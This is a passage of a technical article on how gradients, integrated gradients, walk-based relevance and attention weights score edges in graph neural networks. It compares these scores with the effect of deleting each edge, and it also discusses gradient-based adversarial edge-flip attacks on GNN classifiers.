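| −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.67 |

The mask gradients equal the contributions. They also equal the change in output from setting a message to zero without changing the denominator, which Di Mauro and colleagues describe as an alternative to deletion. The raw gradient instead corresponds to a small step towards deletion.

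The mask gradient and the raw gradient can have opposite signs. In the earlier example of a node with neighbours 6, 3 and 3, an edge carrying a 3 has a mask gradient of +1, which matches the sign of its contribution, and a raw gradient of −1/3, which matches the sign of its removal effect.

Gradients with respect to the normalised matrix rank the edges at one node in the same order as mask gradients do, but they distort comparisons between nodes. For a message of 3, the matrix gradient is 3 whether the receiving node has four neighbours or a hundred, while the mask gradient falls from 0.75 to 0.03. Multiplying each matrix gradient by its matrix entry recovers the mask gradient.

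### Degrees and self-loops in a GCN

A GCN divides by the square roots of two degrees. PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.nn.conv.GCNConv*, the documentation page for the GCN layer in a widely used GNN library, defines the degree of a node as 1 for the self-loop plus the sum of the incoming edge weights. Write $g_u=m_u/\sqrt{\tilde d_u\tilde d_v}$ for the finished message from $u$, and $g_v=m_v/\tilde d_v$ for the one that $v$ sends itself. The gradient for the direction $u\to v$ in a single layer is

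$$\frac{\partial h'_v}{\partial w_{uv}}=g_u-\frac{h'_v+g_v}{2\,\tilde d_v}.$$

The mask gradient is $g_u$ alone. The subtracted term is the same for every edge into $v$, and the 2 comes from the square root.

Suppose node $v$ has feature 0 and four neighbours, which send it the messages 3, 1, 1 and −1 and have no other connections. Counting self-loops, $v$ has degree 5 and each neighbour has degree 2, so normalisation multiplies each message by $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$ and the output is 1.26.

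| Message | Mask gradient | Raw gradient, $u\to v$ | Raw gradient, both directions | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 1 (each) | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| −1 | −0.32 | −0.44 | −0.36 | −0.50 |

In a one-layer model, the reverse edge $v\to u$ carries no message to $v$, but it raises the degree of $u$ and so weakens the message that $u$ sends. For the neighbour that sends 3, the reverse edge has a gradient of −0.24. Adding this gradient to the edge's score moves the score away from the removal effect, because the degree of $u$ no longer affects $v$ once both directions are removed.

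The earlier statement that an edge outside the computation tree cannot affect the output holds for sum or mean aggregation, but not always for a GCN. Because a GCN normalises by node degree, such an edge can affect the output if it changes the degree of a node at the tree's outer boundary.

A self-loop includes a node's own input in the aggregation with a fixed weight, which changes the gradients for its neighbours' edges. In the mean-aggregating layer, four neighbours that all send 5 had gradients of zero. If the node also sends itself 0 through a self-loop, the mean becomes 4 and each neighbour's gradient becomes 0.2. The gradients now reflect how the neighbours move the mean away from the node's own value.

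In a GCN, the raw gradients of all entries of the adjacency matrix, self-loops included, sum to zero, because scaling every entry by the same factor leaves the normalised matrix unchanged. This holds at any depth, with or without biases. In the example, the gradients of the ordinary edges sum to 0.44 and those of the self-loops to −0.44, so a list of scores for the ordinary edges alone doesn't show that the gradients cancel.

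Published formulas also differ in whether they include the change in node degrees. Kim, Yun and Park (2023), in *S-Mixup*, differentiate a GCN's training loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. Their formula accounts for normalisation by a factor of the inverse degree matrix but has no term for the change in degrees. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models*, include that change by applying the chain rule through the normalised matrix to the raw entries.

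### What PyTorch Geometric and Captum compute

Captum is a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, and PyTorch Geometric has a wrapper that applies them to graphs. The wrapper, *captum.py*, creates a mask of ones with one entry per directed edge and differentiates with respect to it. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* multiplies each layer's messages by this mask just before aggregation. A GCN layer has already applied its degree factors by then, so the user gets the mask gradient. All layers share one mask, so the result is a sum over layers. Self-loops that a layer adds have a fixed mask value of 1 and receive no score.

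A user who passes edge weights to the model and differentiates with respect to them gets the raw gradient, because the layer in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gcn_conv* computes the degrees from the weights it receives. On the small GCN above, an edge carrying a 1 would score 0.19 this way and 0.32 through the wrapper. With caching on, however, the layer stores the normalised matrix from its first run and ignores any weights passed later, so no gradient reaches them.

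The tutorial *Explaining GNN Model Predictions using Captum* differentiates the model's output directly with respect to the edge weights. Its model is a five-layer network trained on about 3,900 molecules to predict whether a molecule causes mutations. The raw gradient and the mask gradient are the same for this model because its GraphConv layers do not normalise. With GCN layers the two differ, and the same code computes the raw gradient, with recomputed degrees, and raises no error.

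For graphs with several types of node or edge, the wrapper in version 2.7.0 calls a different masking function. In PyTorch Geometric's *utils.py*, from version 2.6.1, this function applies a sigmoid to the mask by default, and the wrapper does not switch the sigmoid off as it does for ordinary graphs. A mask entry of 1 then multiplies its message by 0.73, and the derivative gains an extra factor of 0.20. The scores therefore describe a network whose messages are all 27% weaker than in the model the user trained. In a ReLU network with sum aggregation and no biases or added self-loops, this would shrink all the scores by the same factor and leave their ranking unchanged, but with biases the ranking may change.

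### Logit, probability or loss

A classifier's raw score for a class is called a logit. In binary classification with a single logit $z$, the probability of the positive class is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss for a positive label is $-\log p$. Their gradients are

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial w}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial w},\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial w}=-(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}.$$

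For one prediction, switching from the logit to the probability or the loss multiplies every edge's score by the same factor, so the order of the absolute values does not change. Using the loss reverses the signs when the label is positive, because an edge that supports the label lowers the loss.

The factor that converts the gradient of the logit $z$ into the gradient of the probability varies between predictions. It is 0.25 at $z=0$ and about 0.018 at $z=4$, so two edges with the same logit gradient can have probability gradients that differ by a factor of 14. A study that pools edges from many predictions and applies one threshold to their probability gradients will mostly select edges from the uncertain predictions.

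This matters for PyTorch Geometric users because the library's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum_explainer* requires binary classifiers to return probabilities. At $z=20$, a probability in single precision rounds to exactly 1, and every edge gets a gradient of zero. In other tasks, the explainer differentiates whatever the model returns. The molecule model in the tutorial returns a log-probability, so its gradient is the loss gradient with the sign reversed. That model has one logit for each of its two classes, and the relevant quantity is the difference between them.

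With more than two classes, the loss mixes the logits. The log-probability of class $y$ has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\log p_y}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial w}-\sum_k p_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w}.$$

The second term is the edge's average effect on all the logits, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model assigns probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to classes A, B and C, and three edges affect the logits as follows.

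| Effect on the logits of A, B, C | Gradient of A's logit | Gradient of A's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0, −2, 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The edge that raises all three logits ranks first by the logit's gradient and last by the log-probability's, because it adds to A's score without favouring A over the other classes. The edge that only lowers B's logit has no effect on A's score but makes A more probable. The probability's gradient is $p_y$ times that of the log-probability, so it ranks the edges in the same order as the loss does, apart from the sign. The choice that matters is therefore between the logit and the quantities computed after the softmax. GRAD, as Ying and colleagues defined it, uses the loss.

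He, Mishne and colleagues trained a one-layer linear network to predict whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, in graphs of 2,000 nodes of which ten are red, ten are blue and the rest are grey. The edge gradients matched the correct explanation, with positive values for edges to one colour, negative values for edges to the other and values close to zero for edges to grey nodes. When they added green as a third class, the gradients for a red prediction were no longer negative for edges to blue and green nodes. They attribute this to the model now being able to learn the evidence for each class separately.

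The formula predicts this for a logit. If a blue neighbour raises only the blue logit, the red logit's gradient for that edge is zero. The gradient of red's log-probability would still be negative, with a magnitude equal to the blue probability times the rise in the blue logit. An edge that counts against the prediction can therefore lack a negative score because of the choice of output.

The loss also requires a label and a set of nodes. For an explanation, the label is usually the predicted class and the set is a single node. Kim and colleagues use "edge gradient" for the magnitude of a gradient of the loss summed over all labelled training nodes. They use it to decide which existing nodes to connect to artificial ones that they add during training. On Cora, they found larger gradients on edges near labelled nodes, and the gradients on edges between nodes of different classes grew during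 training. This may be because, in the formulas above, a node that the model already classifies confidently and correctly has a factor close to zero, so the difficult nodes dominate the sum. A large gradient of the summed loss indicates where the model is still making errors, but gives little information about why it made any one prediction.

### Absolute values and the sign

Captum's *attribution algorithms* documentation describes gradients as the coefficients of a linear approximation to the model, and their absolute values as a possible measure of importance. Its saliency method accordingly returns absolute values unless the user sets an option to keep the sign. PyTorch Geometric's wrapper accepts the same option and keeps the same default.

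For the averaging example, the absolute scores are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, so the neighbour that raises the output most ties with the only one that lowers it. This is reasonable if the aim is to find every edge to which the output is sensitive. Wang and colleagues, for example, look for edges and absent edges that they can flip with little harm, to defend against attacks that infer which graphs a model saw in training. They take the absolute gradient of a node-classification loss, flip the entry with the lowest score and recompute. They don't need the sign because they are looking for effects near zero. Where their method made the attacks ineffective, it kept the drop in performance on a downstream task below 0.05.

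An explanation of why the model chose a class needs the sign of each edge's score, because with absolute values, evidence against the class looks like evidence for it. Setting negative scores to zero, which is also common, avoids this error, but edges that count against the class then look the same as irrelevant ones.

Daza and colleagues tested whether the gradient's sign carries usable information. They used the cosine similarity between two nodes' vectors as the output, instead of a class score. On Cora, with vectors from a graph autoencoder, keeping only the edges with non-negative gradients raised the similarity by 0.118 on average, and keeping only those with negative gradients lowered it by 0.076. The pattern held in nearly all their other combinations of dataset and model. However, their formulas multiply the adjacency matrix by the gradient values, so the edges kept for their negative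 gradients enter the model with negative weights. Part of the drop may therefore come from reversed messages rather than from which edges remain.

Captum's "input times gradient" method is a simple way to keep the gradient's sign. It multiplies each derivative by the input value, which is 1 for a mask of ones or for the edges of an unweighted graph, so the result is the signed gradient. In these cases, it differs from the saliency baseline only in that saliency takes the absolute value. The two also differ in size when the inputs are edge weights other than 1. If the input is a full adjacency matrix, the multiplication sets the score of every absent edge to zero.

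Absolute values cause a further problem when a library stores an undirected edge as two directed ones. Adding the two signed gradients gives the derivative with respect to their shared weight. Averaging them instead halves every score but doesn't change the ranking. The molecule tutorial takes absolute values before adding, so gradients of opposite sign can't cancel.

In the earlier path t – j – k, with features −2, 5 and 3 and an output of 1, the gradient is 1 for j → t and −2 for t → j. Their sum is −1, which has an absolute value of 1, but the tutorial's procedure adds their absolute values and gives the edge t – j a score of 3. The edge j – k also scores 3, so the procedure ranks the two edges equally, although deleting t – j changes the output by 1 and deleting j – k changes it by 3.

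## When the gradient misjudges the removal of an edge

An edge's gradient can differ from the effect of removing the edge because a walk can cross the same edge twice, or because a layer can divide by a degree that depends on the edge. Nonlinear units such as ReLU can also cause a difference. The gradient is the slope of the output at the edge's actual weight of 1, but deleting the edge lowers the weight to 0, and a ReLU can switch on or off in between.

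### Saturation

Suppose the target has one neighbour, with feature 2, and computes a hidden unit with $W=-1$ and a bias of 1. If the edge has weight $a$, the unit's value is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2a)$. A classifier that subtracts this value from 1 has the output

$$f(a)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2a).$$

At $a=1$ the input to the ReLU is −1, so the unit is off and the output is 1. A slightly smaller weight leaves the unit off, so the gradient is 0. Deleting the edge raises the input to 1 and lowers the output to 0, so the removal effect is 1. As the weight increases from 0, the output rises with slope 2 until the weight reaches 0.5, then stays flat. This flattening is called saturation, and it is one of the reasons Ying and colleagues gave for distrusting gradients.

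The gradient can also be too large. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(10a-9)$ has a gradient of 10 at $a=1$ but a removal effect of 1. The gradient can also have the wrong sign, as with $3a-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-0.5)$, which has a gradient of −1 at $a=1$ and a removal effect of +1. He, Mishne and colleagues found that such sign changes between weights 1 and 0 are rare in trained node classifiers but very common in graph classifiers. They also point out that an inactive unit makes the gradient vanish, which hides what an edge would do if the unit were active. A gradient of zero can therefore mean either that an edge is irrelevant or that the prediction depends on it completely.

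### Redundancy

Now give the target two neighbours, each with feature 1, on edges with weights $a$ and $b$:

$$f(a,b)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$$

The output is 1 if at least one of the edges is present. With both present, the input to the ReLU is −1 and both gradients are 0. Deleting either edge alone raises the input to 0, which leaves the unit off, so both removal effects are also 0. But deleting both edges changes the output from 1 to 0.

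Comparing the model's output with and without an edge corrects the error from saturation, which arises because the gradient measures only the local slope. It does not correct the error from redundancy, which arises from scoring edges one at a time. Deleting the edges in sequence does reveal the dependence between them, because once $a$ is gone, the removal effect of $b$ is 1. Recomputing the gradient after each deletion may still miss it. With $a$ deleted, the ReLU's input is exactly 0, where common software libraries set the slope to 0, so $b$ would still score 0.

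The opposite interaction occurs when a positive output depends on both edges being present, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. For each edge, the gradient and the removal effect are both 1, but deleting both edges lowers the output by 1, not 2.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, average the slope over a path from a baseline input to the real one. As *WOMBAT* (2026) states the formula, the average is then multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline. For an edge this difference is 1 if the baseline is a graph with no edges. *A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling of Multiplexed Tissue Samples* (2022) applies the method to edges in this way, scaling all the weights together from 0 to 1:

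$$\mathrm{IG}_e=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial w_e}\Big|_{\text{all weights}=\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

In the saturated example, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the score is 1. In the redundant example, both weights equal $\alpha$ and the ReLU switches off at $\alpha=0.5$. Each edge has slope 1 until then, so each scores 0.5.

| Output | Gradients | Single removal effects | Effect of removing all edges | Integrated gradients |
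|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2a)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The scores in the last column add up to the change in output between the empty graph and the full one. This property is called completeness, and it makes integrated gradients a contribution in the sense defined earlier. But the last three rows have identical scores, even though either edge is enough in one row, the model needs both in another, and the edges act independently in the last. Integrated gradients can therefore show that redundant edges matter, but the scores don't distinguish them from edges that are both needed or that act independently.

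The method also succeeds on the saturated example because the constant 1 is a bias, which stays fixed while the edge weight shrinks. If the constant instead arrives through a second edge with weight $b$, the output is $b-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-2a)$, and deleting $a$ still lowers it from 1 to 0. But when both weights shrink together, $b-2a$ stays negative until both reach 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 throughout and $a$ gets an integrated gradient of 0.

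Integrated gradients rank the edges exactly as the plain gradient does in every sum-aggregating ReLU network without biases, provided any self-loops shrink along with the other edges. As shown earlier, scaling all the edge weights in such a network by $s$ multiplies its output by $s^L$ and doesn't switch any ReLU on or off. The edge gradients therefore scale by $s^{L-1}$, and integrating them from $s=0$ to $s=1$ gives the ordinary edge gradient divided by $L$. Integrated gradients thus take many times as much computation to produce the same ranking.

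According to *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020), integrated gradients systematically underestimate information that travels through many edges, because partly present edges in the upper layers weaken the gradients that reach the lower ones. An example is $f=a+bcd$, where one unit arrives over edge $a$ and another over a route of three edges, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Integrated gradients assign 1 to $a$ and 1/3 to each of the other edges. Deleting any one of the four lowers the output by 1, which matches the plain gradients, since all four are 1. Integration therefore makes the scores worse at predicting the effect of deleting an edge in this example.

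### Fractional graphs

A model trained on unweighted graphs has never received a graph in which every edge has weight 0.3, so its output on such inputs may have little to do with how it treats real graphs. Most of the integral comes from these inputs. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) calls straight-line interpolation ill-posed on a graph. Its method integrates along shortest paths between nodes instead. The paper's objection concerns node features, but I think it is stronger for edges, because features are numbers that can be interpolated easily, while an edge is either present or absent.

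The baseline is also a problem because it should be a neutral input. *WOMBAT* can justify its all-zero baseline because its networks, built by hand to detect patterns in molecules, all detect none in that input. But a graph without edges is not obviously neutral for a model trained on connected graphs. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* notes that a zero baseline changes the graph's degree statistics, which could harm the method.

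With mean aggregation, recomputed degrees and no self-loops, the integral does not even exist. Return to the node whose four neighbours send 3, 1, 1 and −1. If every edge has weight $\alpha$, the factor $\alpha$ cancels and the mean is 1 for every $\alpha>0$. The slope for one edge does not cancel. It is

$$\frac{\partial h'_v}{\partial w_{uv}}=\frac{m_u-\bar m_v}{\alpha\,d},$$

which is the raw gradient from the previous section divided by $\alpha$. The integral of $1/\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is infinite, so the score diverges for every edge whose message differs from the mean.

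Software returns a finite score because it replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. With equally spaced points that end at $\alpha=1$, the edge carrying 3 gets the following scores.

| Number of steps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.46 | 2.59 | 3.74 |

The edge carrying −1 gets the same scores with the opposite sign. Using more steps normally improves the approximation, but here it only makes the scores larger in magnitude.

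A completeness check cannot be used to detect that individual scores are growing with the number of steps. Di Mauro and colleagues choose the number of steps by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output when all edges are removed, which is sensible for the GCN and attention models they study. In the example, the scores add up to 0 at every number of steps, but the change in output is 1 if the software returns 0 for a node with no neighbours. The check then fails by the same amount however many steps are used. Di Mauro and colleagues also caution that completeness does not guarantee that individual scores or their order are correct.

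Common scaling of the edges cancels in every layer of a mean-aggregating network, so all the slopes grow by the same factor $1/\alpha$. Integration therefore again ranks the edges within one prediction in the same order as the raw gradient. The change in scale causes problems when someone applies a fixed threshold or compares the scores with those of another method.

A self-loop of fixed weight makes the integral finite. If the node also sends itself a message of 0, the scores are 1.00, 0.20, 0.20 and −0.60, which add up to the new output of 0.8. Another option is to scale the messages after normalisation, which keeps the denominator fixed and makes the scores equal to the contributions. Di Mauro and colleagues build both versions, applying the scaling factor before or after the degree normalisation or attention softmax, and treat them as answers to different questions.

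### Scoring walks instead of edges

A single number per edge cannot represent the joint effect of several edges. Schnake and colleagues therefore expand the output in products of edge weights. In a piecewise linear network with $L$ layers and no biases, only products of exactly $L$ weights remain, so the output is exactly the sum of parts that each belong to a group of edges. Their GNN-GI method, described earlier, uses nested derivatives to divide these parts further into walks.

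GNN-LRP, their main method, replaces each derivative with a step of layer-wise relevance propagation. Working backwards from the output, it divides each unit's share of the output among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied, and keeps the shares separate according to the nodes they pass through. A setting $\gamma$ gives extra weight to positive connections. For example, if a unit with a share of 2 received 3 through a positive connection and −1 through a negative one, $\gamma=0$ passes down shares of 3 and −1, the same as in GNN-GI. With $\gamma=1$, the positive part counts double, so the shares are 2.4 and −0.4. This shrinks large opposing scores, which reduces noise in deep networks, but the result is no longer the exact effect of each walk.

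On the path t – j – k with features 2, 5 and 3, the walks t → j → t and k → j → t deliver 2 and 3. Adding up the walks that use only the edge t – j gives 2, which is the correct output when only that edge is present. Using the edge contributions, 3.5 for t – j and 1.5 for j – k, would give 3.5 instead, because the contribution of t – j includes half of the walk k → j → t, which also needs j – k.

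Walks capture edges that act one after another, but not the redundant pair above. A walk uses one edge per layer, so two edges that enter the same node in the same layer never belong to the same walk. In $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, the hidden unit is also 0, so it passes nothing down and both walks score 0. Finding such redundancy requires removing sets of edges, and 20 edges have 190 pairs and about a million subsets.

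GNN-LRP has the same computational problem as GNN-GI. In a densely connected subgraph of ten nodes, a five-layer network can have a million walks, and each needs its own pass. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that one backward pass is enough to compute the total for all walks inside a chosen subgraph. At each layer, the method adds up the shares over the subgraph's nodes before passing them on, so computation grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. The user still has to choose the subgraph. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* instead finds the highest-scoring walks, also in polynomial time. Its search is exact for walks between single neurons and approximate for walks between nodes.

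Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by removing nodes in an order chosen to change the output as little as possible. GNN-LRP did best on all seven prediction tasks. GNN-GI, which scores the same walks with plain derivatives, did worse than GNNExplainer on two of the three synthetic tasks and on sentiment analysis. Part of GNN-LRP's advantage therefore comes from damping noisy derivatives, not tracking walks.

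### What happens when edges are flipped

Research on adversarial attacks provides direct evidence about gradients. An attacker tries to change a model's prediction by adding or deleting ("flipping") a few edges. Attackers often use gradients to choose these edges, and they can then measure each flip's actual effect on the prediction.

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, plotted the gradient for entries of the adjacency matrix against the actual change in loss. The gradient was often a poor approximation, and in two of the plotted examples it had the wrong sign. Their attack, Nettack, instead computes the exact change for each candidate edge on a simplified two-layer GCN without ReLU. No unit can switch on or off in this network, but the gradient still differs from the exact change because a walk can cross the same edge twice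 and flipping an edge changes node degrees.

After Nettack, a GCN on Cora classified 1% of the target nodes correctly, compared with 3% after a gradient-based attack and 61% after random attacks. On a network of political blogs, it classified 6% correctly after Nettack, 41% after the gradient-based attack, and 36% after an attack that linked each target to random nodes of other classes. Nettack can also alter node features, and the researchers retrained the GCN after each attack, so these figures don't reflect edge scores alone. Still, the results suggest that choosing edges by gradient can work almost as well as using exact scores on one graph and no better than a crude rule on another.

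*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tries to correct the gradient's error. The paper plots the gradient for four example edges as the edge's weight moves between 0 and 1. The gradient varied smoothly with the weight. Its value at the current weight overstated the average for three edges and understated the average for the fourth. The paper's attack takes the 64 edges with the largest usable gradients and averages each edge's gradient at five weights.

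If only one edge moves, the average slope equals the change in loss from flipping that edge, which one extra run of the model would give exactly. Moving 16 candidates at once saves computation, because it takes 20 forward and backward passes instead of 64 separate runs, but it introduces a small error when edges in the same batch interact.

The repair made little difference. Removing both it and the preselection of candidates raised the attacked models' accuracy by at most 2 percentage points across eight combinations of dataset and model, and lowered it slightly in one. One reason may be that the plain gradient still picks the 64 candidates, so a saturated edge is never reassessed. Another source of error mattered slightly more. Liu and colleagues retrained their model 500 times from different starting weights and found that the gradients of two edges varied enough to reverse their order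 in some runs. This variation is an error for an attacker who has to guess at an unknown model, but not for someone explaining one fixed model, because it reflects a real difference between models.

Interactions between edge flips appear to make the gradient's estimate less accurate still. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of flips at the same node in a two-layer GCN. For each node studied, they found several cases where the gradient had the wrong sign, and several where two flips each moved the loss one way but together moved it the other way. They do not report what proportion of all pairs these cases made up. Their attack avoids gradients and searches over sets of flips with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates.

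In attacks on the prediction for a single node, PRBCD, a leading gradient-based attack, did better than EvA with a budget of one edge flip and worse with two or more. With up to ten flips, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes of the citation network CoraML and EvA failed on 2. Both attacks used the same kind of loss, so the loss is unlikely to explain the difference. The result fits the distinction between the two faults, in that gradients are good enough to find one influential edge but become unreliable when several edges act together.

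EvA's larger advantage in attacks on the whole graph is weaker evidence. With 5% of the edges flipped, it reduced a GCN's accuracy on CoraML to 53%, compared with 66% for PRBCD. But EvA optimises accuracy directly, which a gradient method cannot do. Without that objective, the same search left accuracy at 73%, so most of the improvement came from the objective rather than from avoiding gradients.

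### Scores for absent edges

An attacker also needs to know which edges to add. Absent edges have gradients too, so one backward pass can score both additions and deletions. In Liu and colleagues' attack, absent edges with positive gradients are candidates for addition, because adding them should raise the loss the attacker wants to increase, and existing edges with negative gradients are candidates for removal. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) likewise ranks additions and removals by gradient, flips the top edge and repeats.

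For an absent edge, the gradient is taken at weight 0 and can underestimate the effect of adding the edge, whereas for the existing edge t – j it overestimated the effect of removal. Suppose we add an undirected edge t – k with weight $w$ to the path t – j – k. The output becomes $5+5w+2w^2$, so the gradient at $w=0$ is 5, but adding the edge with weight 1 raises the output by 7. The term $2w^2$ comes from the walk t → k → t, which crosses the new edge twice and so contributes nothing to the gradient at 0.

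Under mean aggregation, the gradient for adding a neighbour that sends $m_u$ is $(m_u-\bar m_v)/d$, but the actual change is $(m_u-\bar m_v)/(d+1)$. The gradient therefore overstates the effect of an addition, while it understates the effect of a deletion. As a result, a list that mixes the two ranks additions slightly too high, especially at nodes with few neighbours. The gradient can also miss the effect of an addition entirely, as it does for deletions under saturation. For example, the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$ has slope 0 at $a=0$, although adding the edge raises it by 1.

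Integrated gradients can also score absent edges if given a different baseline. *HyperAttack* (2023), an attack on hypergraphs (whose edges can join more than two nodes), scores the target's existing connections against a baseline with no connections, and its absent connections against a baseline with every possible connection. The path from the second baseline passes through graphs much denser than any real one, so the concern about unfamiliar inputs is at least as serious there.

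The size of the gradient matrix is another limit. Cora has 5,429 links but about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that the matrix is not sparse even when the graph is. A mask with one entry per existing edge, like the one in PyTorch Geometric's Captum wrapper, is much smaller but gives no scores for absent edges.

Attention weights cannot score absent edges either, because the softmax in a GAT layer runs only over a node's existing neighbours. One could compute the raw score $e_{vu}$ for an unconnected pair from the two node vectors, but turning it into a weight means adding the edge, which lowers the weights of all the existing neighbours.

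## What one attention weight measures

An attention weight is one neighbour's coefficient in the weighted mean that a GAT layer computes. This coefficient is only one of the factors that determine the neighbour's effect on the output. Veličković and colleagues describe the raw score behind the weight as the importance of a neighbour's features to the receiving node, and software still presents the weights this way. For example, *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025), a visual tool for inspecting GNN predictions, displays a GAT's attention scores as a guide to which neighbours mattered most.

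### From the raw score to the removal effect

Suppose node $v$ has three neighbours and no self-loop, and the layer computes raw scores of 1.1, 0 and 0 for them. The softmax exponentiates the scores, which gives about 3, 1 and 1, and divides each by the total of 5 to get attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The layer multiplies each message $m_u=Wh_u$ by its weight and adds the results. Each message is a vector, but we can follow its component in the one direction that matters for the output. If these components are 1, 4 and −2, their weighted mean is $0.6+0.8-0.4=1$.

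Deleting one edge leaves the other raw scores unchanged, because each depends only on the vectors of $v$ and that neighbour. The softmax now divides by a smaller total, so every remaining weight grows by the factor $1/(1-\alpha_{vu})$. Writing $\bar m_v$ for the weighted mean of all the messages, the removal effect in a single layer is

$$\bar m_v-\frac{\bar m_v-\alpha_{vu}\,m_u}{1-\alpha_{vu}}=\frac{\alpha_{vu}}{1-\alpha_{vu}}\,(m_u-\bar m_v).$$

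With $d$ equal weights of $1/d$, this is the earlier formula for mean aggregation, $(m_u-\bar m_v)/(d-1)$.

| Message | Attention weight | Contribution | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.75 |

Deleting the neighbour with the largest weight does not change the output, and the two neighbours with equal weights have opposite effects. The weights also don't rank the contributions correctly, because the neighbour that sends 4 supplies more of the output than the one that sends 1.

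We can also compare a message with the weighted mean of the *other* neighbours' messages, $r_u$. The removal effect then simplifies to $\alpha_{vu}(m_u-r_u)$, so the attention weight is exactly the fraction of the distance from $r_u$ to $m_u$ that the neighbour moves the result. In the example, the first neighbour has a weight of 0.6, but its message and the others' mean are both 1, so removing it has no effect. Attention weights rank neighbours by the size of their removal effects only if these distances are similar across neighbours.

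Unlike the attention weight, a gradient includes the message. If the edge's weight scales the exponentiated score before the softmax normalises it, the gradient is $\alpha_{vu}(m_u-\bar m_v)$. If it scales the finished message, as in PyTorch Geometric's Captum wrapper, the gradient is $\alpha_{vu}m_u$, which is the edge's contribution. Under plain averaging, the gradient that includes normalisation ranked a node's edges in the same order as deletion, but with unequal attention weights the two orders can differ. Suppose the last message is −7 instead of −2 and the weights stay the same. The gradients are then 0.6, 0.8 and −1.4, and the removal effects are 1.5, 1 and −1.75, so the two measures rank the first two edges in opposite orders.

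An attention weight reflects very little of a message's content. In a GAT, the sender affects the raw score only through one number, $\mathbf a_2^\top Wh_u$, where $\mathbf a_2$ is the half of $\mathbf a$ that multiplies the sender's vector. Two neighbours can share this number and otherwise differ completely. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so the weight does not show whether a neighbour counts for or against the predicted class, and a neighbour that counts against it can have the largest weight.

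The weight also excludes anything that happens after the layer. A later layer may shrink the message or not respond to its direction. In a model that Shin and colleagues examined, a message with a weight of 0.9 in one layer was followed by a weight of only 0.25 in the next. Deleting an edge from a deeper network also changes the node vectors from which later layers compute attention weights, so the formula above no longer gives the whole effect.

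### Few neighbours and many neighbours

The weights at each receiving node sum to 1, so each weight is relative to those of the same node's other neighbours. If a node has one neighbour and no self-loop, that neighbour's weight is 1 whatever its features are and however the model is trained, so the weight contains no information about what the model has learned. With a self-loop, the node's own message also receives a weight, and the neighbour's weight is 0.5 if the two raw scores are equal.

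At a node with many neighbours, most weights have to be small. Suppose a leaf with no other neighbours is joined to a hub with 100 neighbours, all nodes have self-loops and all raw scores are equal. The message from hub to leaf has a weight of 1/2 and the message from leaf to hub 1/101, so the edge's average over the two directions is about 0.25. An edge between two nodes with four neighbours each has a weight of 1/5 in both directions. A ranking by attention would place the leaf's edge above this one, although the layer treats all neighbours equally.

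The small weights at the hub describe the layer's arithmetic correctly, because one message among 101 usually moves a mean very little. But they don't show that the model has learned to ignore those neighbours, because selection is judged by comparing a weight with the uniform share. A weight of 0.04 at the hub is four times that share, while a weight of 0.2 at a node with five inputs equals it and so shows no selection.

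In *GraphToolbox*, Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026) correct for this in GATs trained to forecast electricity load in 12 French regions. They multiply each weight by the number of inputs at the receiving node and subtract 1, so a uniform weight scores 0. The weight of 0.04 at the hub would score about 3. This makes selectivity comparable across nodes, but the score still lacks information about the messages.

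### When all nodes have the same features

Some graph datasets have no node features, and researchers often fill the gap by giving every node the same constant vector $h$. The raw scores are then all equal and the softmax gives every neighbour the weight $1/|N(v)|$. The layer's output is

$$h'_v=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)}\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\,Wh\Big)=\sigma(Wh),$$

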